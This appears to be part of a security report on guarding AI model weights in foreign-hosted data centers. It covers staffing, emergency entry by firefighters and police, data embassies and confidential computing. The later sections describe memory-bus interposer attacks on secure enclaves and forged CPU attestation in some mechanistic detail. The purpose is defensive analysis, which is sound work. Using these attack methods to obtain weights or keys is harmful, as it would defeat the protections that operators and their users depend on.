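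The operator's own staff should be the first to respond, even if they are unarmed. They can lock the inner doors, check the cameras and meet the police at the fence, so that officers deal with any intruders outside before anyone discusses entering the building. Unarmed staff can't stop armed intruders and shouldn't try. Against a determined team, having the servers erase their keys automatically protects the weights better than relying on a rescue.

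### Foreign staff, remote cameras and local law

Foreign staff have fewer local ties that the host can exploit, their families may live outside its reach, and the operator can check their records at home. But they rent local apartments, make friends and need visas. In 1987 a US court-martial convicted Clayton Lonetree, a Marine who had guarded the US embassy in Moscow, of spying for the KGB, which had reached him through a Soviet woman who worked there. An operator should rotate its custodians home regularly and make it easy for them to report an approach without losing their jobs. Thiergart and colleagues recommend that custodians report foreign contacts and travel, and that their background checks be repeated every 13 months.

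Cameras monitored from the operator's home country make it harder for a local guard to look away or delete a recording. Staff there can refuse a key request or lock a door, but they can't catch an intruder. The operator should send the video over its own encrypted connection, though the host can cut the link. If an alarm system fails, American rules require cleared staff to occupy the secure room or guards to watch its whole perimeter. An operator could apply the same rule whenever the video stops.

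RAND's *Baseline Security Controls* recommends keeping camera and access records for 90 days, which may be too short against an intelligence service. The NSA's implant in Syria contacted the agency only after several months. If footage were kept for 90 days, any recording of the person who installed the implant would probably have been deleted by then. Keeping records for several years costs little, but local privacy law may forbid it.

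Host law also limits who the operator can employ. Many countries license guard companies and individual guards, restrict private guards' use of firearms, and limit work visas. Some reserve guard jobs for citizens. The authorities can also use a register of licensed guards to identify potential recruits. In Germany, officials check guards' reliability before they start work, and elected staff representatives have a say over cameras that can monitor employees. Thiergart and colleagues are unsure whether the monitoring they want is feasible even in California and Illinois. Before signing a lease, an operator should find out how many foreign guards it may bring, whether they may carry weapons, and whether camera footage may leave the country.

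The host can change these rules later. Russia expelled American staff, then four years later banned the U.S. mission from hiring local employees, and from 12 May 2021 the Moscow embassy limited its consular services to emergencies involving American citizens (Raynaldo, 2021, *U.S. Embassy in Moscow Curtails Consular Services*). An operator could face a similar expulsion or hiring ban, so it should decide in advance which server halls to close if it suddenly loses its foreign custodians or its local guards.

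## Admitting firefighters, inspectors and police

An operator can refuse to hire a guard it distrusts, but it can't choose the firefighters, safety inspectors or police who have a legal right to enter. The host's intelligence service can join them, impersonate them or cause the event that brings them to the site.

### Three legal ways in

Under England's Fire and Rescue Services Act 2004, a firefighter who reasonably believes that a fire has started may break into a building without consent and keep other people out of it. The operator's escorts may therefore have to wait outside.

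In a routine inspection, officials enforce fire, electrical and labour codes by checking exits, wiring, batteries and working conditions. They can ask to see inside a server hall and can return a month later to check whether the operator has fixed a fault.

Police or intelligence officers may also enter under a warrant. Police usually show it, but an intelligence service might not. Britain's Intelligence Services Act 1994 lets a minister authorise entry onto private property and does not require anyone to tell the owner. Germany's reform would give its intelligence services comparable powers.

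The table compares rules for police searches and safety inspections in three possible host countries. The rules come from Britain's police and workplace-safety acts, Germany's code of criminal procedure and occupational safety act, and India's criminal procedure code of 2023.

| | Britain | Germany | India |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice | None in advance; police show the warrant on arrival | None in advance for a search; labour inspectors come during working hours | None in advance; police show the warrant on request |
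| Force | Police may use reasonable force; safety inspectors can bring a constable if they expect obstruction | Police may force locked doors | Police may break in if the occupier refuses entry |
| Escorts | A manager can ask to watch a safety inspector take equipment apart, unless the inspector thinks this would harm the safety of the state | The occupier may attend a search; labour inspectors can demand an escort | The occupier may attend, and police must bring at least two independent witnesses |
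| Photography | Safety inspectors may take photographs and recordings | The occupational safety act mentions tests and measurements but not photographs | Police must film the search and send the recording to a magistrate |
| Removal of equipment | Police may take a computer away to sort through its contents elsewhere | Police must list what they took if the occupier asks | Police must give the occupier a copy of a signed list |

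The German rule on working hours gives little protection to a site that operates around the clock. German police who search a computer may also search remote storage accessible from it, if they might otherwise lose the data. Staff should therefore never leave a machine at the site logged in to the company's systems in its home country.

British fire investigators may bring anyone else they consider necessary, and they may dismantle and keep what they find. A specialist from an intelligence service might therefore be able to accompany them without pretending to be a firefighter. In the UAE, the public prosecutor can authorise a search without a judge reviewing the request first.

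The Indian rule on filming is the most useful of these to an operator, although the recording goes to the state. An operator elsewhere can ask the host to put a similar rule in its investment agreement, with a copy of the recording for each side.

### The fire at Amazon's data center in the UAE

On 1 March 2026, at about 4:30 p.m., objects struck an Amazon Web Services (AWS) data center in the UAE and started a fire. According to AWS's updates in Khaleej Times' *Amazon data centre in UAE confirms fire incident, services impacted* (2026), the fire department shut off power to the building and its generators while it fought the fire. More than five hours after the strike, AWS was still waiting for permission to turn the power back on. At 6 a.m. the next day, AWS couldn't say when power would return.

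The authorities eventually cut power to two clusters of Amazon's data centers, according to CNA's *Amazon's AWS reports outage after UAE datacenter struck by 'objects'*. AWS later confirmed that the objects that struck were drones. 404 Media's *Amazon Data Centers on Fire After Iranian Missile Strikes on Dubai* reports that recovery required repairs, coordination with local authorities and checks that the buildings were safe for staff. In some places, water from fire suppression had caused further damage.

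Nothing in these accounts suggests espionage, and firefighters have good reason to cut the power before they spray water around electrical equipment. But the case shows that firefighters command the building in an emergency. Amazon was not allowed to run the generators it had for this kind of failure.

An operator therefore can't count on generators to keep its cameras and intrusion alarms working, so the cameras and alarms in the closed rooms need their own small batteries. A camera and recorder that together draw 20 watts use about half a kilowatt-hour a day, less than a typical car battery holds.

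*Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery* (Markovic, 2026) reports that AWS said in September it could not restore data held only in Bahrain or only in the part of its UAE region that caught fire on 1 March. In Bahrain the company had "exhausted every option", according to Geo News' *Amazon says unable to reactivate UAE, Bahrain data centres* (2026). Most customers had already moved elsewhere. Neither report blames the fire department for the loss.

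The same thing could happen to an operator's camera recordings and door logs, which is another reason to send them home continuously.

### Soviet firefighters in the American embassy

On 26 August 1977, fire broke out on the eighth floor of the U.S. embassy in Moscow. The top three floors affected held classified documents and equipment and were normally closed to Russians. Ambassador Malcolm Toon let in Soviet firefighters with American monitors but refused at least two requests to enter the tenth floor, according to NZPA's *Devastating blaze sweeps through Moscow embassy*, a news report from the time.

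Two American diplomats later described the night in an account published by ADST (2014), an association that collects diplomats' recollections. William Brown, the embassy's political counselor, recalled that the Soviet fire chief kept returning to Toon on the street and finally warned him that he might lose the whole building unless the firefighters got full access. Toon gave way and ordered the last Marine guards out. Brown said that firefighters in brand-new uniforms turned out to have opened safes, and he described major losses of classified material.

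James Schumaker, then a junior officer, remembered the first fire crews as poorly trained young men with leaky hoses. He thought it unlikely that any of them were KGB officers but had little doubt that some later arrivals were. He said American military officers stayed on the tenth floor to watch the firefighters and keep them out of the safes.

The evidence suggests theft in 1977 but does not prove it. Brown gave his interview 21 years later, and neither man identified a particular agent. Toon told reporters within days of the fire that he knew of no compromise, but he had reason to be reassuring, and he conceded that Soviet personnel might have got in without anyone monitoring them.

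Officials later said the damage was particularly severe because Toon had kept firefighters out of the most sensitive areas, according to the Los Angeles Times' *150 Forced to Flee Blaze at U.S. Embassy in Moscow*. During a smaller fire in 1988, the embassy let Soviet firefighters in, and Americans escorted them at all times, according to an embassy spokesman cited in the Los Angeles Times' *Fire Hits Aging U.S. Embassy in Moscow*.

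The escorts failed in a larger fire on 28 March 1991. Sparks from a welder's torch apparently started the fire, which spread up an elevator shaft. The embassy called the fire brigade at once, and 180 firefighters came, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Fire Puts U.S. Moscow Embassy Out of Business* (1991). The Marines accompanied them for about half an hour, then had to leave because their respirators were running out.

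The Soviet firefighters then had free access to the building for about two hours. The Los Angeles Times' *Soviet Firefighters Stole U.S. Documents at Embassy* reports, from the State Department's first detailed account of the losses, that they took computer disks and papers, some of them classified, from offices that staff had left before they could lock every safe. The department's preliminary review found that nobody had broken into the most sensitive areas, which were locked, and found no evidence that coding equipment had been stolen.

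The 1991 theft is much better supported, since the U.S. government formally protested the missing items. It is less clear who took them. The Los Angeles Times' *KGB Snooped During Embassy Fire, U.S. Says* (1991) repeats a Washington Times report that four KGB officers dressed as firefighters removed secure telephones and communications equipment. That report is hard to reconcile with the State Department's findings. Lawson, who ran the embassy's communications unit, writes that security staff saw three suspected KGB "firemen" evade a checkpoint and leave in a taxi.

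There is no good evidence that the Soviet Union started either fire. It could simply wait for one, because the building was a firetrap.

The locked rooms protected secrets better than the escorts did, but two people risked their lives to secure them. Lawson and a colleague stayed behind to lock the communications unit and collect safe combinations and emergency cryptographic keys. Thick smoke surrounded them when they opened the door, and the emergency exit led to the fire, so they escaped through the front entrance. In a data center, the machines can erase their own keys, so nobody has to stay behind.

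### What to do at the door

The operator should invite the local fire brigade to tour the site before any weights arrive. Firefighters can learn the exits, power switches and water valves while there is nothing to steal. The operator and the brigade can also agree where crews will assemble and which doors the brigade's keys will open.

During an emergency, the guards should let the fire crew through and check identities while it works. A colleague abroad can call the brigade's control room, on a number the operator already has, to confirm the incident and how many people were sent. Cameras at the gate can record faces and helmet numbers, and guards can count people in and out. These checks would expose an impostor who joined the crew on the street, but not an intelligence officer whom the brigade had put on its own list.

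Brown thought Toon had made a mistake by standing on the street, where the fire chief could keep pressuring him. An operator can avoid this by authorizing a manager at the gate to open every door, while only staff abroad, whom the fire chief can't pressure in person, can restore cryptographic keys.

For planned inspections, the operator can put most of what inspectors need to see outside the closed rooms. This includes the fire alarm panel, pumps, electrical switches and backup batteries. If an inspector has to enter a server hall, the operator can move that hall's work to other halls and erase the keys before opening it.

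| Zone | Who may need to enter | Precautions | Before normal work resumes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yard and plant rooms | Firefighters, inspectors, utility crews | Escort and camera recording | Staff check locks, panels and cable openings |
| Offices | Firefighters, inspectors, police | No weights or keys on office computers | Staff check for devices if anyone was there alone |
| Server hall, by appointment | Inspectors | Work moved away and keys erased; escort throughout | Staff compare racks with photographs and check the firmware |
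| Server hall, in an emergency | Firefighters | Keys erase automatically; escort only if it is safe | Staff examine every rack that was out of sight |
| Key room | Firefighters, or police with a warrant | Keys erase automatically | The operator replaces any machine that was out of sight |

An inspector may reasonably object that an idle hall is cooler and quieter than one in use. The operator can provide temperature and power records, or run the hall with test software and an open model while the inspector measures it. With these precautions, the host can't use a planned inspection to get weights or keys, as long as the escort can see the inspector's hands. If the host insists on inspecting a live hall without notice, the operator should still be able to detect tampering, though with less confidence.

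Good fire protection gives outsiders fewer reasons to enter. Air-sampling detectors can find traces of smoke before anyone sees a flame, so staff can shut down the affected rack early. Fire-resistant walls can keep a fire in one hall. Inert gas can put out a fire without water by lowering the oxygen level, but it does little to cool hot equipment, which may reignite when air returns. Lithium battery fires are especially difficult to extinguish, so the batteries belong in a separate building. Even with these measures, the fire brigade still has the right to check that a fire is out.

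Sealed racks help investigators afterwards. Each rack should have a lock, a numbered seal and a battery-powered sensor that records when the door opens. Firefighters have little reason to open a rack if its power is off and it shows no smoke or heat. But a broken seal is ambiguous after a real fire, because heat, water or an axe may have broken it.

The operator should examine every server that was out of sight, since a visitor could have altered any of them. At the pace assumed for new servers, examining a hall of 400 would take eight weeks. If fire-resistant walls divided the hall into four equal rooms and outsiders entered only one, it would take two weeks. The operator may prefer to scrap the cheaper parts rather than examine them. It should return keys only to machines that have passed the examination.

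Automatic key erasure and this inspection prevent anyone from using an emergency entry to copy the weights on the spot. The inspection may detect an implant left behind, but it could also miss it.

### When safety and secrecy conflict

If someone may be trapped, or the fire could spread to other buildings, the operator must let firefighters into any room immediately. Staff need this instruction in writing, because a guard who fears losing his job over a security breach may hesitate.

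The interlocking doors at the entrances to closed rooms could trap staff in an emergency, so exit doors have to open from the inside without a badge, even when the power is off. Someone inside could use these exits to let an accomplice in, so they need alarms and cameras. Inert gas is also a hazard, and people need a clear warning and time to leave before it fills a room.

Automatic key erasure removes a reason for staff to stay in a burning building, but false alarms then interrupt the service. A hall that has four false alarms a year and needs six hours to restart after each would lose 24 hours a year, or about 0.3 percent of its operating time. The operator can reduce this loss by having the system erase keys only when two detectors go off, provided staff can also trigger the erasure by hand.

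Frequent false alarms can also make people slow to leave. Lawson writes that alarms at the Moscow embassy often went off for no reason, so when one sounded in 1991, he went to reset it and get another cup of coffee.

Erasing keys because police have arrived is legally riskier than erasing them because of a fire. Britain's Regulation of Investigatory Powers Act 2000 lets the authorities require someone to hand over a key or the decrypted data. In India, refusing to help with decryption can bring up to seven years in prison. An employee who wipes machines on seeing a warrant may be accused of obstruction or destroying evidence.

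It is safer to have the machines erase their working keys whenever anyone opens a rack without approval. The master keys remain abroad, so the stored data still exists and the operator can contest the order in court or obey it. The police may still object to losing what was in the machines' memory. Local lawyers should review the mechanism before the site opens, because a court may see it as a deliberate attempt to defeat searches.

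When police show a warrant, staff should read it, call a lawyer and ask which records the officers want. The operator may be able to supply those records from an office, without anyone entering a server hall. If the officers insist on going in, staff should accompany and film them where the law allows, and write down the serial number of everything the officers touch or remove.

A secret warrant doesn't give the operator this chance. But the site is never empty, so officers who want to stay hidden need a pretext, such as a repair or an inspection, or help from someone inside. The host may be able to compel that help. Britain's Investigatory Powers Act 2016 can require telecommunications companies to help carry out a hacking warrant and forbids their staff to reveal it.

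An automatic alarm sends a signal to the operator's home country when the door opens, so no local employee has to break a secrecy order to report the entry. The operator can therefore probably detect secret entry to the closed rooms, unless the officers can defeat the sensors or enter as approved visitors. What they could then learn from a running server depends on the protections in its chips.

### Whether diplomatic protection could help

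Embassies have the strongest legal protection against entry. Under the Vienna Convention on Diplomatic Relations of 1961, officials of the host state may not enter an embassy without the head of mission's consent. The drafters considered an exception for emergencies and left it out. Toon therefore had the right to keep firefighters off the tenth floor.

Consulates have less protection than embassies. The Vienna Convention on Consular Relations of 1963 also requires consent to enter their working areas, but lets the host assume consent if a fire or other disaster requires prompt action. A host that wanted to get its own people inside could use this exception by staging a convincing false alarm.

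Consent to entry can come with conditions. After a fire at the Soviet embassy in Washington in 1961, a Soviet diplomat agreed to let American authorities investigate there if someone from the State Department was present, according to Davis's *Memorandum of Conversation*. The investigators decided that someone inside had set the fire, and the diplomat rejected their finding. An AI operator could similarly ask that a diplomat from its home country watch any search of the server halls.

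Neither convention covers a private company's data center. Some Gulf governments have proposed digital embassies, also called data embassies, which could fill that gap.

Estonia created the first data embassy, in Luxembourg. Russia's annexation of Crimea in 2014 had made the Estonian government think harder about how to keep its data available in a crisis, according to Euronews (2019). Estonia and Luxembourg signed a treaty on 20 June 2017 that makes the premises inviolable, like those of an embassy. Luxembourg's government then submitted the treaty to parliament (Chambre des Députés, *Projet de loi*, 2017).

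Estonia wanted a separate treaty because it was unclear whether the Vienna Convention covered a room of servers. Microsoft's *Diplomatic immunity for data* quotes Laura Kask, an Estonian official, as saying her country didn't want to be the first to test this in court.

The arrangement still depends on the host. Luxembourg's government owns the data center that houses the servers, according to OECD OPSI, which studies innovation in government. Under the treaty, reproduced in *Luxembourg Info Agreement* (2022), Luxembourg provides the premises in working condition and must give Estonia's representative access. Estonia was mainly protecting itself against losing its data at home. An operator that distrusts its host would want much more control of the building.

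The Gulf proposals come closer to what an AI company needs. Bahrain has had a data embassy law since 2018, and the UAE has made data embassy agreements with France and Italy, according to Computer Weekly's *Data embassies and US embargo halt give Saudi AI hope*. Saudi Arabia's draft Global AI Hub Law, published on 14 April 2025, proposes three types of hub, and data embassies that would host the data and services of a "foreign entity" under foreign law, according to Clyde & Co's *Saudi Arabia releases a draft Global AI Hub Law redefining digital jurisdiction* (2025). Computer Weekly reports that the draft would forbid the Saudi state to intrude.

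The Saudi consultation closed on 14 May 2025. Introl, a vendor, expected a final law in early 2026 in its article *Saudi Arabia Pioneers Data Embassies as First G20 Nation*, but the draft was still under review in June, according to *The Data Sovereignty Paradox* (2026). The law could eventually cover a private company's site, but an operator can't rely on it until it takes effect, and some hubs would also require an agreement between Saudi Arabia and another government.

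Investors may doubt a promise that the host can revoke. Stephen Beard, who arranges property deals for Knight Frank in Dubai, praised the Saudi proposal to Computer Weekly but asked, "Who decides the law in Saudi Arabia?" An agreement with the operator's home government would be harder to revoke than a domestic law. A company could also seek compensation under an investment treaty, if one applies, but it would have to prove what happened, and arbitration can take years. The United States has such a treaty with Bahrain but not with the UAE or Saudi Arabia.

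An agreement with the host state also can't stop an attack from outside. Brookings points out that it can't guarantee the physical safety of the computers, and Amazon lost data in Bahrain eight years after that country passed its data embassy law.

Even the strongest promise from a host state offers limited protection against covert entry. The American embassy in Moscow was legally inviolable, yet American officials concluded that Soviet firefighters had stolen from it. The ambassador's recourse was to protest to the Soviet foreign ministry, and a company has less standing to do that.

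A treaty increases the host's loss if its spying is discovered, because the host would have broken a formal commitment to another state, but by itself it does little to make discovery more likely. In the earlier calculation of whether spying is worthwhile, doubling the loss would deter the host far less than the twentyfold improvement in detection. An operator negotiating with a host should therefore ask for the right to film every visit, have an independent witness present, keep its records abroad, and examine the servers before turning them back on, as well as for a declaration that its site is inviolable.

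## Keeping weights secret in chips the host can reach

A server that runs a model has to decrypt the weights, so anyone who reaches it during a fire, an inspection or a search under warrant is close to a readable copy. Confidential computing is meant to keep that copy inside the chips. Schneier, in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, describes using it to protect customers' data from a cloud company that might look at it, whereas the operator of an AI data center needs it to protect the weights from outsiders who enter its own building.

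### From encrypted disk to first answer

The weights arrive on an encrypted disk, and its key stays in the operator's home country. To use the weights, the server starts a confidential virtual machine, a computer simulated in software whose memory the processor encrypts with a key that no other software on the server can get. *AMD SEV-SNP* (Asad, McClurg and Woodhead, 2026) describes how this works on AMD's server processors. Intel's equivalent is TDX, and an older Intel system, SGX, protects single programs. The processor encrypts data on its way out to the memory modules and decrypts it on the way back, so the data is readable inside the processor's package.

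On AMD's processors, a small security processor on the same chip takes a fingerprint of the virtual machine's starting software. It goes through memory one page (a 4-kilobyte block) at a time. In simplified form, the fingerprint after page *i* is

*d*ᵢ = H(*d*ᵢ₋₁, H(*page*ᵢ), *address*ᵢ)

where H is a hash function, which turns any data into a short number that nobody can feasibly reproduce from different data. Changing one byte, or loading the pages in a different order, changes the final fingerprint. The fingerprint doesn't cover programs that the virtual machine loads later, so the operator should put all the software that handles weights into the starting image.

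The AI chips are graphics processors (GPUs). Gu and colleagues explain that Nvidia's protection for them depends on a confidential virtual machine on the main processor (CPU), which sets up the GPU and sends it work. The virtual machine and the GPU agree on a secret and use it to encrypt the traffic between them, because someone with access to the server could listen in on that connection. The GPU also signs its own attestation report.

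The virtual machine then sends both reports to the key server at home. The key server checks the signatures and the fingerprint, and confirms that the firmware is recent enough and that debugging is off. It should pin the manufacturer's root certificate.

Anyone can copy a valid report, so the key server also has to check that this one is new and comes from the machine on the other end of the connection. AMD's reports have 64 bytes for this purpose, which the virtual machine fills in itself. It can hash a random number the key server has just sent together with the public key of its own encrypted connection, and put the result there. Someone who replays the report can't complete the connection, because the matching private key is inside the virtual machine.

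If everything matches, the key server sends the key for the weights. The virtual machine decrypts the weights and encrypts them again to send them to the GPU. The GPU decrypts them into its own memory, where Gu and colleagues say code and data have to be in plaintext during computation.

| Stage | Where the weights are readable | Whom the operator has to trust |
|---|---|---|
| Disk arrives | Nowhere at the site | The people who hold the key at home |
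| CPU and GPU attest | Nowhere at the site | Both chipmakers, for the chips' identities and firmware |
| Key server releases the key | Nowhere yet, but the virtual machine now has the key | The key server's staff and their list of approved software |
| Virtual machine decrypts the weights | Inside the CPU package; the memory modules hold ciphertext | The CPU's maker, the operator's own software, and anyone who can touch the running server |
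| Weights move to the GPU | Nowhere on the connection | Nvidia's driver and firmware |
| GPU computes answers | In the GPU's cores and memory | Nvidia, and anyone able to open the GPU's package without destroying it |

Chipmakers appear in most rows of the table. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) points out that the design does not stop a manufacturer and a spy agency from jointly producing valid attestations for a fake machine. They could not necessarily read a protected area that was already running, but the fake machine could request keys. Few host states have jurisdiction over a leading chipmaker, so this risk concerns an operator mainly if the host has a close ally that does.

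### Three attacks on the memory wires

The CPU's memory modules usually sit in sockets outside its package, so someone who opens the server can reach the wires between the CPU and the modules. They can then place an interposer, a device that observes or alters the traffic, between a module and its socket. In 2020, Lee, Jung and colleagues showed in *An Off-Chip Attack on Hardware Enclaves via the Memory Bus* that the addresses on these wires are unencrypted and reveal which parts of its memory a program uses.

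At that time such equipment cost around $170,000, according to *TEE.fail*, by Chuang, Seto and colleagues. That price would not have deterred a state, but it let defenders dismiss the threat as a laboratory exercise. In the autumn of 2025 three attacks brought the cost down to between $50 and $1,000. They were WireTap, described in SecurityWeek's *WireTap Attack Breaks Intel SGX Security*; Battering RAM, covered by The Hacker News (2025); and TEE.fail, built by Chuang and colleagues. The chipmakers responded with short notices, including Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) and AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025).

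| | WireTap | Battering RAM | TEE.fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware affected | Intel SGX on servers with DDR4, the older type of memory | Intel SGX and AMD SEV-SNP with DDR4 | Intel SGX and TDX and AMD SEV-SNP with DDR5, the newer type |
| Access needed | Physical access to the server | Physical access to fit a device, which the attacker activates later | Physical access, plus control of the operating system's core |
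| Equipment cost | Under $1,000 | $50 | Under $1,000 |
| What the researchers obtained | The key that signs a server's SGX attestations | Reading and writing of SGX-protected memory; an Intel key used for attestation; false attestation on AMD | An Intel attestation key from a fully updated machine; signing keys from inside an AMD virtual machine |
| Vendor response | Intel: outside the scope of its protection | Intel: outside the scope, though a memory-integrity mode on newer processors can help | Intel: still outside the scope. AMD: no mitigation planned |

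The researchers worked on servers they controlled, with no guards and no time limit. Nobody has publicly reported such an attack on a working AI data center. A state's engineers could presumably make the equipment smaller and faster than the academics did with second-hand parts.

### Equal data, equal ciphertext

All three attacks exploit deterministic encryption. If the processor writes the same data to the same address twice, it produces the same ciphertext both times. Suppose a program stores a 0 or a 1 at one address, and someone is watching the wires. The ciphertexts here are shortened to two characters:

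| Write | Data | Deterministic encryption | Encryption that changes with every write |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | A7 | A7 |
| 2 | 1 | 3C | 91 |
| 3 | 0 | A7 | 5E |
| 4 | 0 | A7 | D2 |

An observer who sees the third column can tell that writes 1, 3 and 4 are the same. If he learns once that A7 stands for 0, he can read every later write to that address without the encryption key. The processor includes the address in its calculation, so a 0 stored at another address would look different, and he would have to work out the values there separately. He would learn nothing from the fourth column.

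A secret key can leak in the same way. While signing, a processor may repeatedly fetch a value from a short table, using a few bits of the key each time to choose which one. If the table has 16 entries, each fetch the observer recognizes reveals four bits, so 64 fetches reveal a 256-bit key. Chuang and colleagues recovered Intel's attestation key by watching a single signature.

Battering RAM exploits the weakness differently, by redirecting memory addresses so that the attacker can record ciphertext and put it back later. The processor accepts the old ciphertext because it still decrypts correctly.

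Weights are much harder to recognize than table entries. The encryption works on 16-byte blocks, and a block of eight 16-bit weights can take 2¹²⁸ different values, too many to list. An attacker would therefore usually go after keys. There may be exceptions, since a timeline by Unmitigated Risk lists a 2024 attack, HyperTheft, that extracted model weights from patterns in ciphertext.

The chipmakers know how to avoid this weakness. Intel's older SGX for personal computers varied the encryption with every write, but it supported only 512 megabytes of encrypted memory. According to Chuang and colleagues, Intel gave up that protection to reach a terabyte on servers. Intel has said that it can't change the encryption engine in existing processors with an update. AMD added ciphertext hiding, which stops other software on the server from reading the encrypted memory. It doesn't stop someone monitoring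 the wires, and Chuang and colleagues extracted keys from a recent AMD processor with this feature.

### How a forged CPU report undermined the GPU's

The key server relies on two reports. The GPU's report shows that a genuine Nvidia chip is in protected mode. Only the CPU's report shows that the software requesting the key is the approved version and runs in a confidential virtual machine. Chuang and colleagues could use a stolen Intel key to sign a CPU report for software that ran with no protection.

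They then found that they could present a GPU report from a different computer as their own. They demonstrated this on two applications built with Phala Network's dstack toolkit, one of which was a front end for a language model. Both applications passed Nvidia's attestation while running outside any protected area, so a customer who checked both reports would have sent private questions to an unprotected machine.

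Chuang and colleagues did not report extracting a key from an Nvidia chip, and they did not read the memory inside a GPU's package. That memory sits next to the computing cores, under protective layers and dense wiring, with no socket for an interposer. Gu and colleagues say opening the package to probe it is difficult and likely to destroy the chip. Nvidia's design doesn't try to prevent such probing, but none of the three 2025 attacks attempted it.

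A thief who forges a CPU report can get the key for the weights from the key server and decrypt a copy of them elsewhere, without reading the GPU's memory. If the operator re-encrypted the weights on arrival, the key won't decrypt the copy that the host made at the border, so the thief also needs a disk from inside the site. The key server can make forgery harder by recording which GPUs belong in which server and rejecting any other combination. This would expose a GPU report borrowed from an unrelated computer, but not the forged CPU report itself.

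### The vendors' exclusion and the host state

These attacks suggest a general reason not to rely on confidential computing abroad. Chipmakers don't promise to protect a running machine from active tampering, and leave that problem to whoever physically hosts it. A host state can take physical control of the machine for an hour. If that is long enough to obtain something that leads to the weights, attestation can't protect them from the host state.

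**Chipmakers exclude active physical attack from their threat models.** AMD gives this exclusion as its reason for planning no mitigation. Intel says its memory encryption offers limited confidentiality against attackers with physical capabilities, and no protection against altered or replayed data. Memory encryption does protect against passive theft, so a firefighter who pockets a memory module gets only ciphertext.

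**AMD's design assumes that the physical host is trustworthy.** A cloud company usually both houses the server and runs its software. Asad and colleagues, who work for Confidential.ai, say the design treats the company as trusted in the first role but not in the second, and treats technicians who handle switched-off hardware as untrusted. That should cover tampering in a customs shed, but Battering RAM makes the distinction between switched-off and running hardware less clear, because someone can fit the device while the server is off and activate it once the server is running.

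**A host state can gain temporary physical control of the servers.** Soviet firefighters had unsupervised access to the American embassy in Moscow for about two hours in 1991, and customs can hold a server for weeks. An escorted inspection gives much less opportunity.

The most doubtful premise is that an hour is enough. A visitor normally has to switch a server off to fit anything between a memory module and its socket. This erases the weights and their key from memory, and the server has to attest again before it gets the key back. An hour in a hall without power therefore doesn't expose the weights directly.

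The visitor could leave a device behind and wait for the server to return to work, but the operator's staff might find it when they examine the racks. He could instead take the server's attestation key and leave nothing behind. On Intel machines, that key depends on the chip and its firmware, so it is available even when the operator's software and weights are not. *WireTap* took less than 45 minutes to get one, according to *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*. A press account relayed in Briefly's *New physical attacks are quickly diluting secure enclave defenses* gives three minutes for TEE.fail, but that probably doesn't include the time to fit the equipment.

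The visitor would also need control of the operating system. Someone alone with a server may be able to boot it with his own software, unless the operator has set it to boot only software the operator has signed.

AMD's design gives a visitor less to steal than Intel's. Sakurai (2026), in *TEE Anchor*, notes that Intel's attestation keys pass through main memory, where an interposer can observe them. AMD's security processor signs attestations itself. On a recent AMD server, the visitor would therefore probably have to leave a device in place while the virtual machine ran.

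The argument is strongest for Intel servers left unwatched for an hour, and weaker for AMD servers. In either case, the operator can respond to an unsupervised visit by treating the exposed CPUs' attestation keys as stolen, removing those CPUs from its approved list and installing new ones from its store of inspected spares. This is fairly cheap because the GPUs, which account for most of a server's price, can stay in use if they pass inspection.

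### Tying a machine to a building or an owner

Attestation shows what software a machine is running, but not where the machine is. A thief could buy a genuine server, take his time attacking it in a workshop, and then use its valid attestation reports to request the operator's keys. Several recent proposals close this gap.

*Proof of Cloud* (Rezabek, Kilbourn and colleagues, 2025) adds a second signature. Many servers contain a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a security component that has its own keys and records what software the machine started. The company that runs the data center certifies those keys, and a remote user checks that the CPU's report and the TPM's report describe the same machine. The researchers built this on Intel servers in Google's cloud and proved mathematically that, under their assumptions, an attacker can't combine reports from different machines. AMD's processors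 currently lack some of the records the method needs.

Sakurai's design is simpler. Every server CPU with these protections has a unique number. The organization that owns the machine signs a certificate for that number, and the key server checks that the certificate and the attestation report identify the same chip. In tests this added about five milliseconds, compared with 300 to 550 milliseconds for the TPM reports in *Proof of Cloud*. The difference hardly matters if the operator checks a server only when it starts. Sakurai's method is more useful because it works with both Intel and AMD and lets the owner withdraw a certificate without waiting for the chipmaker.

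An operator that owns its servers can get the same effect with the list of chip identities it already uses to check new deliveries. It should then avoid the optional signing key that AMD issues to cloud providers as a group. Asad and colleagues explain that the certificates for this key leave out the chip's number, so the operator could not approve chips individually.

These methods work well against a thief with his own server, but not against one who has reached the operator's:

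| Who asks for the weights' key | Ordinary attestation | List of approved chips, or TEE Anchor | Proof of Cloud |
|---|---|---|---|
| A forger with a key from a chip he bought himself | Key server accepts | Key server refuses | Key server refuses |
| A forger with a key from one of the operator's Intel chips | Accepts | Accepts until the operator removes the chip | Probably refuses, unless he can also sign with that server's TPM |
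| An approved server at the site with an interposer inside | Accepts | Accepts | Accepts |

Both papers explicitly assume the site itself is safe. Sakurai excludes attackers who can physically reach the organization's machines, including by tampering with them in the supply chain. Rezabek and colleagues treat the data center as a neutral third party, reasoning that a cloud provider caught attacking its own servers would lose far more in reputation and revenue than it could gain.

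That is reasonable for a cloud company, which depends on its customers' trust, but it doesn't apply to an intelligence service that enters the same building. The service has no customers to lose and may expect the operator to take the blame. The Proof of Cloud Alliance, a group with a similar name, keeps a shared register of chips and their locations. Sakurai reports that the alliance's checks include witnesses who visit the machine and radio tags that show tampering. A witness can confirm a server's location on the day of the visit but would not see someone open it a month later.

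### Checks at startup and new hardware

Before Battering RAM, some of the same researchers developed a cheaper attack called BadRAM, which cost about $10 and needed access to a memory module only once (De Meulemeester, *BadRAM*, 2025). It made two memory addresses lead to the same place, which was enough to defeat AMD's attestation. AMD's processors now check for this at startup, and their attestation reports show whether the check finished. An operator should require reports showing that it did, because the check would catch a module altered this way in customs.

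The check doesn't catch Battering RAM, whose device behaves normally while the server starts and redirects addresses afterwards. Intel's integrity mode keeps checking while the server runs, so it can help against this attack, but it doesn't stop someone who only reads the signals on the wires, as in TEE.fail.

De Meulemeester names two thorough remedies. One is stronger memory encryption, which he says Intel, AMD and Arm have all abandoned. The other is to build the memory into the processor's package, which limits its size and prevents later expansion. GPUs already have built-in memory, so the CPU and its exposed memory modules are the weaker part of an AI server.

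In their SL5 draft, Thiergart and colleagues similarly want AI chips that receive encrypted weights and decrypt them only inside the chip, without relying on the CPU. Ascend-CC, a research design from 2024, works this way. With such a chip, an interposer on the CPU's memory would capture only encrypted weights, and an attacker could not obtain the key with a forged CPU report alone.

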